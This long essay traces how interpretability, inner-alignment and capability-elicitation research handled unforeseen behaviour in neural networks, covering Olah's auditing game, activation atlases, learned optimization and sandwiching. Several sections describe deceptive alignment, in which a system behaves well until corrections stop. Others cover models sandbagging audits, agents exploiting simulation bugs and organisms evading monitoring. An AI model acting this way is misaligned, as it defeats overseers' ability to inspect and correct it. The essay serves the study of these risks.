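The hide-and-seek paper is itself a partial counterexample. In their closing discussion, Baker and colleagues say that the agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulation. Some hiders, for instance, escaped from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. The researchers call these exploits "unwanted behaviors", cite *Concrete Problems*, and want research into building simulations without them. They list riding boxes among the exploits, though they had earlier presented it as the fifth stage in the growth of the agents' skill.

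A weaker counterexample appears in the comments on *Two small experiments on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post. One commenter imagined asking a superhuman language model for a brilliant solution to the alignment problem, and then for the biggest risks of that solution. The commenter later added that the best objection "may involve daemons", the forum's name for unwanted processes with goals of their own that might arise inside a trained system. This worry was about what a language model could contain rather than who might misuse it, but the commenter did not develop it.

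## Inspecting networks: what interpretability and inner-alignment researchers concluded

Radford and colleagues came across the sentiment neuron while trying to build a better text classifier. Another team at OpenAI, named Clarity, wanted to find such things on purpose. Its leader, Chris Olah, had published little about how this might make advanced AI safer, so the safety researcher Evan Hubinger discussed it with him at length and wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which appeared on the Alignment Forum on 1 November 2019. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.)

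Hubinger warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah commented that the post described his views pretty accurately, though he gave much of the credit to the people around *Distill*. Some of the wording is probably still Hubinger's, because the post describes networks' faults in terms from a theory he had co-written that June.

### A second chance before release

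Hubinger saw interpretability's most important use as giving developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a second shot without a penalty. Developers would inspect a system before releasing it, and if it had learned a dangerous proxy for what they wanted, they would discard it and train another.

Developers would not need this second chance if they could list a network's contents in advance, so Olah's position accepts the claim that networks have unforeseen contents. Caruana had concluded that doctors should use a model they could read, because nobody could read the pneumonia network. Olah thought people could learn to read the network. He also thought the field had grown too used to not understanding networks. He compared it to someone who has only ever seen people build bridges by piling up wood, and so would not notice that nobody had analysed the structure.

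His team wanted inspectors to find faults without having to "get lucky", and measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out what the first one did, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes.

When an inspector finds nothing wrong with an ordinary network, nobody can tell whether the network is sound or the inspector missed something. The game avoids this problem because the flaw is planted, so the inspector's answer can be scored against it. Olah hoped that people who could reliably win the game would also catch faults that nobody had planted. That is a big step, because players know there is something to find and can stop once they find it, and because the planted flaw is one that a person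 thought of.

### Why Olah thought people could read networks

Olah told Hubinger that he differed from many safety researchers mainly in believing that very strong interpretability was possible. Looking back in 2025, Dario Amodei also wrote that the conventional wisdom for decades was that people could not understand these models. Olah compared the task to turning a finished program back into code that people can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought that networks learned meaningful features and that, with enough effort, people could go through every neuron.

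He also had a theory about how this would change as models improved.

| Model | How easy it is to read | Olah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Very easy | It has a few coefficients with plain meanings |
| Early image networks such as AlexNet | Hard | They have too little capacity for full concepts, so they rely on confused ones |
| Better networks, up to about human level | Increasingly easy | Their concepts become clearer |
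| Networks well beyond human level | Harder again | Their concepts are still clear, but alien to people |

The evidence for this was thin. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, was easier to understand than AlexNet, from 2012. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, and his group had chosen InceptionV1 for an earlier article because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons the group was still investigating. Ilyas and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that no explanation could be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks used non-robust features. If they were right, even the better networks of 2019 contained much that would be hard to describe in words using Olah's method.

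Another weakness of inspecting a network neuron by neuron is that an inspector may find a concept in one place and miss the others where the network stores it, as the sentiment neuron showed.

Olah also saw a benefit in networks containing things nobody had foreseen. Developers could train a network to make predictions, never let it act, and study its insides to learn about the world. Hubinger calls this "microscope AI". A microscope version of Google Translate would show people what it had learned about languages instead of giving them translations. Caruana's team did something similar on a small scale when they learned about their hospital records by reading their model.

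A microscope is useful only if the network has learned things that people do not already know. This is the closest Olah comes to claiming that a system may have unforeseen abilities, but he was describing knowledge that people would extract and use, and he presented it as an opportunity. He generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared networks to an alien organism that can do things people cannot program a computer to do. In that comparison, people know what the network can do but not how it does it.

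### Giving feedback on a model's reasons

Part of this position was already in print. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined several ways of looking inside InceptionV1. For each neuron, a computer generates a picture that strongly activates it, such as a floppy ear. The researchers then estimate how much that neuron contributed to a label:

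$$\text{contribution} \approx a_i \, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activity and $z_c$ is the network's score for label $c$. Suppose a floppy-ear neuron has an activity of 2, and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 1.5 for each unit of activity. The neuron then contributes about 3 to the score. This is an approximation, because one neuron's effect can depend on the activity of others.

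They suggested using such tools in training. People can teach a model by rating its answers, but this fails if the problem rarely shows in the answers. Discrimination may be spread thinly over many decisions, or a decision may have bad consequences that never occur in the training examples, as with the asthma rule. If people could see the model's reasons, they could reward it for reaching correct answers for good reasons.

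Olah and colleagues also warned that training a model to look good in the interface may teach it to fool the people using the interface. An interface used in training this way can't also serve as an independent check on the model. They noted that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and that a person would need hours to go through all the detectors that slightly affect an answer.

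### The baseball and the great white shark

A year later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to map a whole layer of InceptionV1 at once. Olah was one of them. They made a map like this:

1. Run a million randomly chosen training pictures through the network, and record the layer's activity at one random spot in each.
2. Arrange the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
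3. Divide the map into a grid and average the records in each square.
4. Generate a picture that would produce this average activity, and estimate which labels it supports.

"Activation Atlas" compared the parts of its map that supported the labels "grey whale" and "great white shark" to see how the network told the two animals apart. The shark's part showed something that looked like a baseball, alongside water and fins. The same detector seemed to respond to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale made the network label it a great white shark, and a bigger baseball made it answer "baseball".

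The researchers found other oddities in the same way. The network used its detector for steam locomotives to recognize divers' air tanks, and it associated woks with noodles. To check that these weren't flukes, they tried ten such patches on 1,000 pictures each. The patches produced the intended wrong label about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* (2019) reports that noodles worked on 45% of pictures and some other patches on as many as 93%.

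Carter (2019), announcing the work on Google's research blog, called the baseball a shortcut, but the noodles fit that term better. Noodles probably appear with woks more often than with frying pans in the training pictures, so a careful person could have found that cue in the data. Sharks do not appear with baseballs, so nobody could have found the baseball cue by counting what appears together in the pictures. The network had apparently reused one detector for two things that look alike.

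This is good evidence for the claim that networks have unforeseen contents, and also for Olah's cure. The people who designed the sentence pairs for BERT had guessed the shortcut beforehand, as Zech and colleagues had guessed that networks might recognize the hospital. By contrast, Carter and colleagues wrote that their map revealed the misleading patches "before we knew to look for them". The map could still miss a lot, because it shows only activity on the sampled pictures and so would not show a fault that appears only with unusual inputs. Averaging can also hide rare features. Carter and colleagues had tested only one network, and they did not think the method was the best way to search for such patches systematically.

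In OpenAI's March 2019 announcement, Olah and Ludwig Schubert connected the result to safety. They wrote that "our lack of understanding handicaps our ability to audit neural networks" and, where the stakes are high, to make sure they are safe. They said the maps let people discover "unanticipated issues", and gave the noodles as an example. This is probably the clearest contemporary reading along these lines from people working on AI safety, since Olah and Schubert named a case and drew the inference themselves. However, they said only that nobody had anticipated these faults, not that nobody could have. The faults were all mislabelled pictures, and Olah and Schubert did not suggest that the network might have unknown abilities.

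Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of Wyoming, was more cautious. He told WIRED in *Shark or Baseball?* (2019) that networks were growing faster than researchers' ability to interpret them. Olah himself told the magazine that people doing this work often worry "that maybe you're fooling yourself".

Shah featured the maps in the highlights of the Alignment Newsletter. He was "pretty excited" that people could now make adversarial examples by hand, which he thought clearly showed that they were learning something real about the network. This is a good argument, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale makes the network label it a shark. He thought the next step was to use such tools to fix networks.

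He also thought the method worked because it was limited to the kind of pictures the network was trained on. Most possible inputs are nothing like those, and he saw little to gain from understanding what a network does with them. That is reasonable for random noise, but the company would want to know what its network does with apples on unfamiliar trays, which also differ from the training pictures.

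### Shah's hope that networks will think more like people

Shah gave his own reason for optimism in an interview with AI Impacts on 6 August 2019. He guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they became more powerful, because they would use features that people also use. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called this belief unusual.

Shah argued that a network trained on a narrow range of data can use many features that people ignore because they are no use elsewhere. Tray colour, for instance, works for sorting one company's apples, but a network sorting apples in every packing shed in the world would need to look at the skin. He expected that broadly trained systems would need concepts such as objects, causes, three-dimensional space and deception, since these help in many situations. He imagined researchers finding a neuron that responds when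 one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other. He admitted that part of this was "raw intuition".

Sixteen days later, in writing about adversarial examples, he said that models do not use the features that humans use. The two views are compatible if the later one is about narrowly trained networks, and he had said in the interview that all AI systems of the time were trained on narrow data.

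Shah's prediction closely resembles Olah's. He noted the similarity when he summarized the interview in the Alignment Newsletter about five months later, and said he had not known Olah's views at the time of the interview. That makes the agreement more impressive, but the two were drawing on some of the same evidence, since Shah had used Olah's work on image networks in the interview to explain what he meant. Like Olah, he expected sufficiently intelligent systems to find alien concepts eventually, but he thought systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people could understand, and could then help with their successors.

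If Shah was right, networks would become more predictable as well as easier to interpret. Designers could guess that the next system would have a concept of deception, though they still would not know how the system used it.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was also an optimist. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was hopeful about using interpretability to deal with learned goals, while MIRI was pessimistic.

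### Doubts on the forums

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of safety proposals, asked what it would mean for readable code to be "faithful" to a network. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, answered that the code should be able to replace the network without changing its final accuracy, and could leave out anything that didn't affect accuracy.

Goh's standard is worrying for auditing, because networks with almost the same accuracy can behave very differently on unusual inputs, as McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT did. Code that matched a network only in accuracy might leave out the rare behaviour an inspector needed to find. But Goh said the team was not interested in approximations, so he may have had a stricter test in mind.

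Dai also thought correcting a system by commenting on its reasoning would be a very inefficient way to program. Another commenter pointed out that engineers find it hard to secure a large codebase that wasn't designed to be secure. Even if a network were translated perfectly into readable code, developers might therefore still be unable to trust its millions of lines.

Someone else asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play Go far better than people. Olah had not been able to study it, but he guessed that it had concepts human players lacked and hoped people could understand them with effort. He said this was already true of ordinary image networks, from which he had learned a great deal about telling dog breeds apart.

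Olah accepted that his progress had been with vision models and that the approach might fail for language models, very large networks or systems that plan. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought image networks were impossible to understand, and he objected to critics changing the standard for success as progress was made.

In another forum thread around the same time, a sceptic described a "wave of optimism" about interpretability and complained of getting no good answers to objections. Shah replied that if AI advanced gradually, inspection was the sort of ordinary engineering practice that would let people notice problems before they became catastrophic. The sceptic found that more plausible and said the complaint was about people who expected interpretability to solve alignment. It seems right to distinguish noticing problems from solving them. The baseball example shows that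 a tool can help people notice a fault, but Carter and colleagues did not repair the network.

A third participant argued that explanations need not be perfect. Engineers design bridges with approximate physics, and the bridge does not exploit the errors. Similarly, the participant reasoned, if an explanation of a network is wrong 10% of the time, the network is probably not doing anything catastrophic in exactly those cases. The participant soon qualified this after realizing that a network might sometimes work against its inspectors. Olah's second chance has the same limit. Hubinger says it works only as long as the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools.

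### Learned optimizers and their goals

The idea that a network might deceive its inspectors came from theory. Forum writers had worried for some time about "daemons" inside trained systems. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) stated this worry more carefully and hoped to replace the word "daemon", which they thought made the systems sound too human.

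"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well on the "base objective", the measure its programmers chose. Most trained networks probably aren't optimizers, but training might produce one that searches in pursuit of its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

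If a learned optimizer with weights $\theta$ always finds the best strategy $\pi$ for its own objective, then

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training scores the strategy on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$ but does not compare $O_{\text{base}}$ with the learned objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so the two can differ as long as they lead to good behaviour in training.

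For example, suppose programmers reward a system for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The system may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If it later meets blue doors and other red objects, it may travel skilfully to the wrong place. This resembles the apple shed example, except that the maze system keeps all its skill and uses it for something else, whereas the apple network just gets worse when the trays change. Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" to mean making the learned objective match the base objective, and "outer alignment" to mean choosing a base objective that matches what people want.

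They also give a reason why training might produce such a system. Suppose training can do a total amount of work $P$, spread over $N$ situations that each need a different strategy. Building a network that does an amount of work $x$ for itself in every situation costs $f(x)$. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As an invented example, suppose $P$ is 1,000 and a search that adds 20 to each situation takes 400 to build. With 10 situations, each gets 100 without the search and 80 with it, so the search leaves each worse off. With 100 situations, each gets 10 without it and 26 with it. Training on more varied tasks therefore favours learned search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it conflicts with the usual advice to fix shortcuts with more varied data, because that variety may remove the red doors and also make a learned optimizer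 more likely.

They call the most worrying case deceptive alignment. For example, in a five-round game, the programmers want the system to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The programmers correct it only after the first two rounds. If it goes to B at once, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times. A system that understood this would behave perfectly until the corrections stopped.

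Such a system would need a goal that extends beyond the next correction, some understanding of what the programmers were selecting for, and an expectation that the corrections would end. Hubinger and colleagues did not know how likely this was, but no test of the system's behaviour during training would reveal the problem. They also warned that anyone who selected a system by inspecting its internals might have to be better at finding problems than the system was at hiding them.

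### Which discoveries the theory drew on

Hardly any of this came from surprises in real networks. Hubinger and colleagues mention adversarial examples once as a close analogy, because in both cases many solutions besides the intended one do well in training. They do not cite the tank detector, the pneumonia models, biased word vectors, the sentiment neuron or GPT-2. They thought the closest existing work was a few systems that seemed to run their own learning procedure, but researchers had been trying to produce those. Their main illustration is evolution, which selected people for having offspring even though people sometimes choose not to have any.

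They deliberately left out concrete cases. They expected learned optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. They also said that researchers could hardly check for one, because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer or could interpret networks well enough.

The strongest claim about what a trained system might contain came from theory. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a future network might have a goal nobody had chosen, and might hide it, whereas people who studied real networks concluded that these might contain an unexpected cue or detector. Hubinger and colleagues also wrote that a system could end up with a powerful search procedure "even if its programmers never intended it to do so". That comes close to claiming that a system could have unforeseen abilities, because a system that can search can find plans for situations it has never met.

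"Risks from Learned Optimization" made the strongest claim and had the least evidence for it. The paper described its work as speculative and said that current systems did not produce dangerous learned optimizers. It held that designers could learn when training produces such systems, and it aimed to find out so that people could predict or prevent it. The baseball finding tells us much less about advanced AI, but Carter and colleagues could test it by pasting a baseball onto a picture of a whale.

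### What became of the auditing game

The auditing game later combined the two approaches. In 2021 a forum post proposed automating the auditor's work. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute described a game in which one team trained some models to perform below their ability, and the other team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models.

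## Capability elicitation and the early cases

Most people who inspected networks before 2020 were looking for faults. Since then, safety researchers have put a lot of work into capability elicitation, which means finding out how much a model can do by using prompts, examples, further training, tools or readings of its internal activity. In both kinds of search, people look for something in a network that nobody put there. Few later writers treated the early discoveries as forerunners of elicitation, and the comparison works for only some of the early cases.

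### A maximum that nobody can observe

Suppose testers can choose from a set $E$ of elicitation methods, and $s(e)$ is the model's score on a task under method $e$. The model's capability on that task is its best score over all the methods:

$$C = \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

Nobody can try them all. If testers have tried only a subset $T$, the best score they have seen is a lower bound on $C$, and the elicitation gap is the difference:

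$$\text{gap} = C - \max_{e \in T} s(e) \ge 0$$

Testers can narrow the gap by trying more methods, but they can't measure what remains of it, because they don't know $C$.

The value of $C$ depends on what $E$ includes. If it includes unlimited retraining, the apple network is capable of grading tulips, and any large network is capable of nearly anything. A useful definition therefore limits the effort, for instance by capping the number of examples or the amount of computing power. Two laboratories that set different limits can honestly report different capabilities for the same model.

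The lower bound also holds only for true scores, which testers estimate from a limited number of questions. If a tester tries 100 prompts on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model only guesses whatever the prompt, each measured score will typically be about 5 points away from 50%. If those errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores will be around 62%, which would look like a modest ability. Testing the best-scoring prompt on new questions would reveal the mistake.

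### Six characters that produced a summary

GPT-2's summaries are the clearest early example of a prompt changing a score. Writers on the web often put "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary of a long text. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, let GPT-2 continue, and kept the first three sentences. They then repeated the test without the prompt.

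They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. Different versions count the shared words, the shared pairs of neighbouring words, or the words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order.

| Source of the summary | Words | Word pairs | Longest sequence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialised system | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
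| The article's first three sentences | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the hint | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

The hint raised the average by 6.4 points, although the network was the same in both tests. Someone who had tested GPT-2 with only the plain article would have underestimated it by at least that much.

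This is good evidence that the prompt matters but weak evidence that GPT-2 could summarise. Even with the hint, GPT-2 barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, and it scored slightly worse than them on matching word pairs. Its summaries often focused on the end of the article or confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

Radford and colleagues concluded that people can use ordinary language to make a model perform a particular task. They noted that they could have tested many more tasks, but said GPT-2 was undoubtedly no better than random on many practical ones. They assumed the model would probably fail at a task they hadn't tested, whereas an evaluator today would worry that it might have an unknown ability to do it.

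### Drawing out or putting in

Later in 2019 another team at OpenAI, which included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, tried to get more out of a half-sized GPT-2 by training it on human judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described the procedure:

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of a text, and a person picks the best.
2. A second network learns from many such choices to predict which continuation people will prefer.
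3. Further training adjusts GPT-2 to score well with the second network, with a penalty for moving far from the original GPT-2.

The full reward for a continuation $y$ of a text $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the second network's score, $\rho$ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to the continuation, $\pi$ is the probability that the adjusted one gives to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

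The average of that logarithm over the adjusted model's outputs helps address the old objection that the engineer put the ability in. Suppose the original model writes cheerful continuations once in every 100 attempts, and training makes it write only those, in the same relative proportions as before. The average is $\ln 100$, about 4.6. In one test on a small GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues kept the average near 8, which is enough for the adjusted model to write only what the original would write about once in 3,000 attempts.

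If a model already did something once in 3,000 attempts, it seems fair to say that training drew the behaviour out. But there is no natural cut-off for how rare the behaviour can be beforehand, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text.

For cheerful or vividly descriptive text, 5,000 human choices were enough to adjust the model. People preferred the adjusted model's continuations 86% of the time, and 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that this might be related to the sentiment neuron, since earlier work had shown that a network trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labels. They used a feature that nobody had requested to explain why an ability was easy to bring out. This pre-2020 reading is closer to elicitation than anything OpenAI wrote when it announced the neuron,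 but it is a single cautious remark about how much data they needed and has nothing to do with hidden dangers.

Training the model to summarize articles took 60,000 human choices. The adjusted model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, skipping any irrelevant opening. People preferred its output even to summaries written by humans, though not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues warned that people might have been looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, training had rewarded copying because of that shortcut, and the high score partly reflected the judges' habits. Scores can therefore overstate an ability as well as understate it.

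Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, got better results with a large, high-quality set of human comparisons. Models trained on these comparisons beat both the human-written summaries of Reddit posts and much larger models trained only to imitate such summaries. A tester who judged the large models by their performance after imitation training would therefore have set the bound on their ability too low. The models trained on comparisons also wrote news summaries nearly as good as the human ones, without any training on news.

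### What a failed prompt proves

What a failure proves became a more pressing question after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and users could set it a new task by describing the task or giving a few examples. *GPT-3*, a blog post from the model's early days, compared story openings from four slightly different prompts to show how much the quality could vary. The post points out that if GPT-3 fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt didn't work.

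Gwern Branwen, who had spent June 2020 experimenting with GPT-3, stated as a general rule that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. The wording echoes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Branwen asked whether any prompt works, rather than whether a given one does. He compared GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test, because it is hard to do well by accident but easy to do badly on purpose.

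In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. OpenAI had also given GPT-3 ten sample translations before asking it to translate from French. Other researchers later found that labelling the two texts "French" and "English", with no samples, worked better. They suspected that GPT-3 had continued the ten samples as if they were a story.

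Another of his examples is weaker than it looks. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, but they asked them through a text-adventure game built on it. When someone put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly. The game probably did make it perform worse. But GPT-3's output was partly random, so retrying only the failed questions should produce some successes, even with the same system and prompt.

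Branwen's rule needs qualifying in both directions. A success does not prove knowledge if the prompt gave away the answer, or if a person picked the best of many attempts, because that person's judgment contributed to the result. Branwen read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but only about five of GPT-3's.

A failure can't prove that an ability is absent, but it can be good evidence. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks some ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 80% of the time if it were there. After one failure the probability that the model has it falls to

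$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

and after three independent failures it falls to about 0.8%. In practice the failures will not be independent, because the same tester tends to make the same kind of mistake. It is also hard to know where a figure like 80% should come from.

The way a model fails can also help show whether it lacks an ability. Branwen tested whether GPT-3 could learn from examples to tell if a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones. However many examples he added, GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities. This is better evidence that the ability is missing than a series of near misses would be.

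A model may also have several ways of doing the same task. A forum writer noticed that GPT-3 could sort lists of integers with one kind of prompt but did worse with a plain description or a few worked examples. The writer wondered whether the other prompts triggered an inferior method or a corrupted version of the same one. The definition of capability as a maximum still works in either case, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will get the good method.

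In the same discussion of prompts, Branwen used GPT-2 as a precedent. He wrote that few people would have guessed that adding "TL;DR:" would make it summarise, and that few would guess what GPT-3 could do with the right prompt. He asked what other abilities were "latent, waiting to be exposed by someone stumbling across the right prompt". He connected an earlier discovery to elicitation more directly than any other writer considered here.

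### From a user's rule to a research programme

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presented elicitation as practice for aligning more powerful AI. GPT-3 had presumably absorbed enough about illnesses to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text, so it tended to write what such a stranger might. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways to get its best advice, even when the people training it knew less about medicine than it did.

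She contrasted this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its designers could bring out its playing strength without understanding its moves, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Health advice has no such automatic score. If the people scoring the answers can't recognise the best ones, neither prompting nor training will reliably produce them, and the testers won't know what they have missed.

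Her main proposal, "sandwiching", provides a partial check. Researchers choose a task where the model's ability falls between that of two groups, such as programmers and non-programmers. The programmers train one copy of the model. The non-programmers then try to train another copy to the same standard, without help or data from the programmers. Suppose the programmers bring the model to 80% and the non-programmers only to 55%. The non-programmers' methods then fall at least 25 points short of what the model can do. The shortfall may be larger, since the programmers may not have found the best method either.

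One commenter, who liked the proposal, gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a general solution to the sandwiching problem without major new ideas. People have faced a version of it for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who is an expert in law. The commenter also expected that the most impressive demonstrations would look good to human judges without being good. The copied summaries of 2019 are a small example of this. Cotra replied that people had so far put little effort into the problem, so nobody knew how hard it was.

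Another commenter extended her reasoning to other subjects. If GPT-3 had more medical knowledge than the average person, it presumably also had more knowledge of chemistry, mechanics and politics, so it might be broadly superhuman while seeming less capable than people. The commenter did not fully believe this, because GPT-3's medical knowledge might be so mixed up with everything else it had learned that nobody could separate it out. In that case, it would be misleading to say that GPT-3 could give good advice but did not.

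Open Philanthropy later asked researchers to apply for funding to measure such things. In the call for proposals, Steinhardt's *Measuring and forecasting risks* used the term "alignment gap" for the difference between what a model can do and what it does in practice. For example, a coding assistant may write correct code when the prompt contains professional code, but buggy code when the prompt contains a beginner's. An image generator may produce better pictures if the prompt mentions Unreal Engine, a popular graphics program.

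An alignment gap differs from an elicitation gap. Suppose a coding model solves 40% of problems with a beginner's prompt and 70% with the best prompt anyone has found. The 30-point difference is an alignment gap that everyone can see. The elicitation gap is whatever the model could solve beyond that 70%, and publishing the best prompt does not reduce it.

Steinhardt also had to decide what counts as drawing out an ability. He did not count it as misalignment if a model improved after training on the dataset used to test it, or after receiving clearer instructions. He considered it ambiguous if the model improved after training on the general format of the task, since this might have taught it to understand the request. These rules are sensible for deciding whether a model withheld its best answer. Someone assessing what a dangerous user could do with the model would include all of these methods,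 because the user could try them too.

The call for proposals also asked for work on unexpected emergent capabilities, meaning new abilities that appear as models grow. How quickly they appear varies greatly. When OpenAI made its models four times larger, one translation score rose from 5 to 25. On a test of physical common sense, making the model 1,750 times larger raised the score only from 65% to 85%.

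*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) states that large models often have capabilities that "their designers do not initially realize". For example, GPT-3 learned some arithmetic without being specifically trained in it, and users discovered the Unreal Engine trick only after the model behind it was released. Because models are hard to release safely if nobody knows what they can do, the paper recommends that large research groups scan their models for abilities that nobody has yet observed. It also suggests trying to predict a model's abilities from its weights alone, which might reveal some that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

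They proposed hiding known functions in a model to test whether a detection method finds them. This is the same idea as Chris Olah's auditing game, and it could provide the missing 80% figure in the calculation above. If a team finds 40 of 50 planted abilities, it has some reason to expect to find about 80% of natural ones. The estimate will be too high if planted abilities are easier to find than natural ones. It would also be unreliable if the model deliberately performed below its ability.

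Other well-known texts took up related ideas. A large group of Stanford researchers led by Rishi Bommasani (2021) treated emergence, meaning behaviour that training induces but nobody explicitly builds, as a defining feature of large general-purpose models. Paul Christiano and two colleagues (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows instead of what a person would believe. At Anthropic, Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a large model's particular abilities are unpredictable even though its average error is predictable. The idea had reached policy by 2023, when Markus Anderljung and colleagues cited unexpected dangerous capabilities as one reason to regulate the most advanced models. These ideas resemble some of the early discoveries, but that does not show that the writers had those discoveries in mind.

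### Which early cases the later texts cite

A writer claims an earlier case as a precedent by presenting it as an example of what the writer is describing. A passing citation uses the case for some other purpose. If a writer does neither, any link to the case is one the reader has made.

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues cited several precedents. They wrote that earlier work had documented "interesting learned functionality" in language models, such as a 2015 network with cells that tracked quotation marks and line length. They were more inspired by a 2018 finding that a network trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages. They also cited the sentiment neuron paper as a sign that language models could perform particular tasks.

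Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) mentions the neuron only in passing, as an "adorable" stage in the progress towards GPT-3. It wrongly attributes the neuron to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, rather than to the earlier network trained on Amazon reviews.

| Text | Earlier case | What the writers use it for | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues, 2019 | Quotation cells, translated names, sentiment neuron | Earlier networks that learned more than their stated task | Precedent |
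| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Sentiment neuron | A possible reason why few human choices were enough | Passing |
| *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020 | Sentiment neuron | A stage in the growth of OpenAI's models | Passing |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | GPT-2 | A new ability that appeared as models grew | Precedent |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | Adversarial examples, the copies of BERT | Examples of how to study a phenomenon, and of noisy measurements | Passing |
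| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Digital organisms that "played dead" | Simple systems can also evade monitoring | Precedent, but for evasion |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Adversarial examples | Attackers can make systems fail | Passing |

The series of precedents comes from language models. OpenAI's researchers traced the first part in 2019 as a record of progress, and Branwen and Steinhardt extended it from GPT-2 to later models. Steinhardt came closest to making this a safety question by asking whether anyone could have predicted from GPT-1 that GPT-2 would perform tasks without being trained on them.

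Neither Steinhardt nor Hendrycks and colleagues mention the best-known stories about shortcuts, such as the tank detector, Caruana's pneumonia model and the biased word vectors. *Unsolved Problems* has 213 references, and the only one about pneumonia concerns an X-ray classifier, which the paper cites to show that hospitals are a high-stakes setting. Tom Dietterich, whose insect classifier had relied on bubbles, gave feedback on the paper, but it does not mention his classifier either. Cotra also leaves the early discoveries out of her statement of the problem and her account of existing work, which relies mainly on the summaries of 2020.

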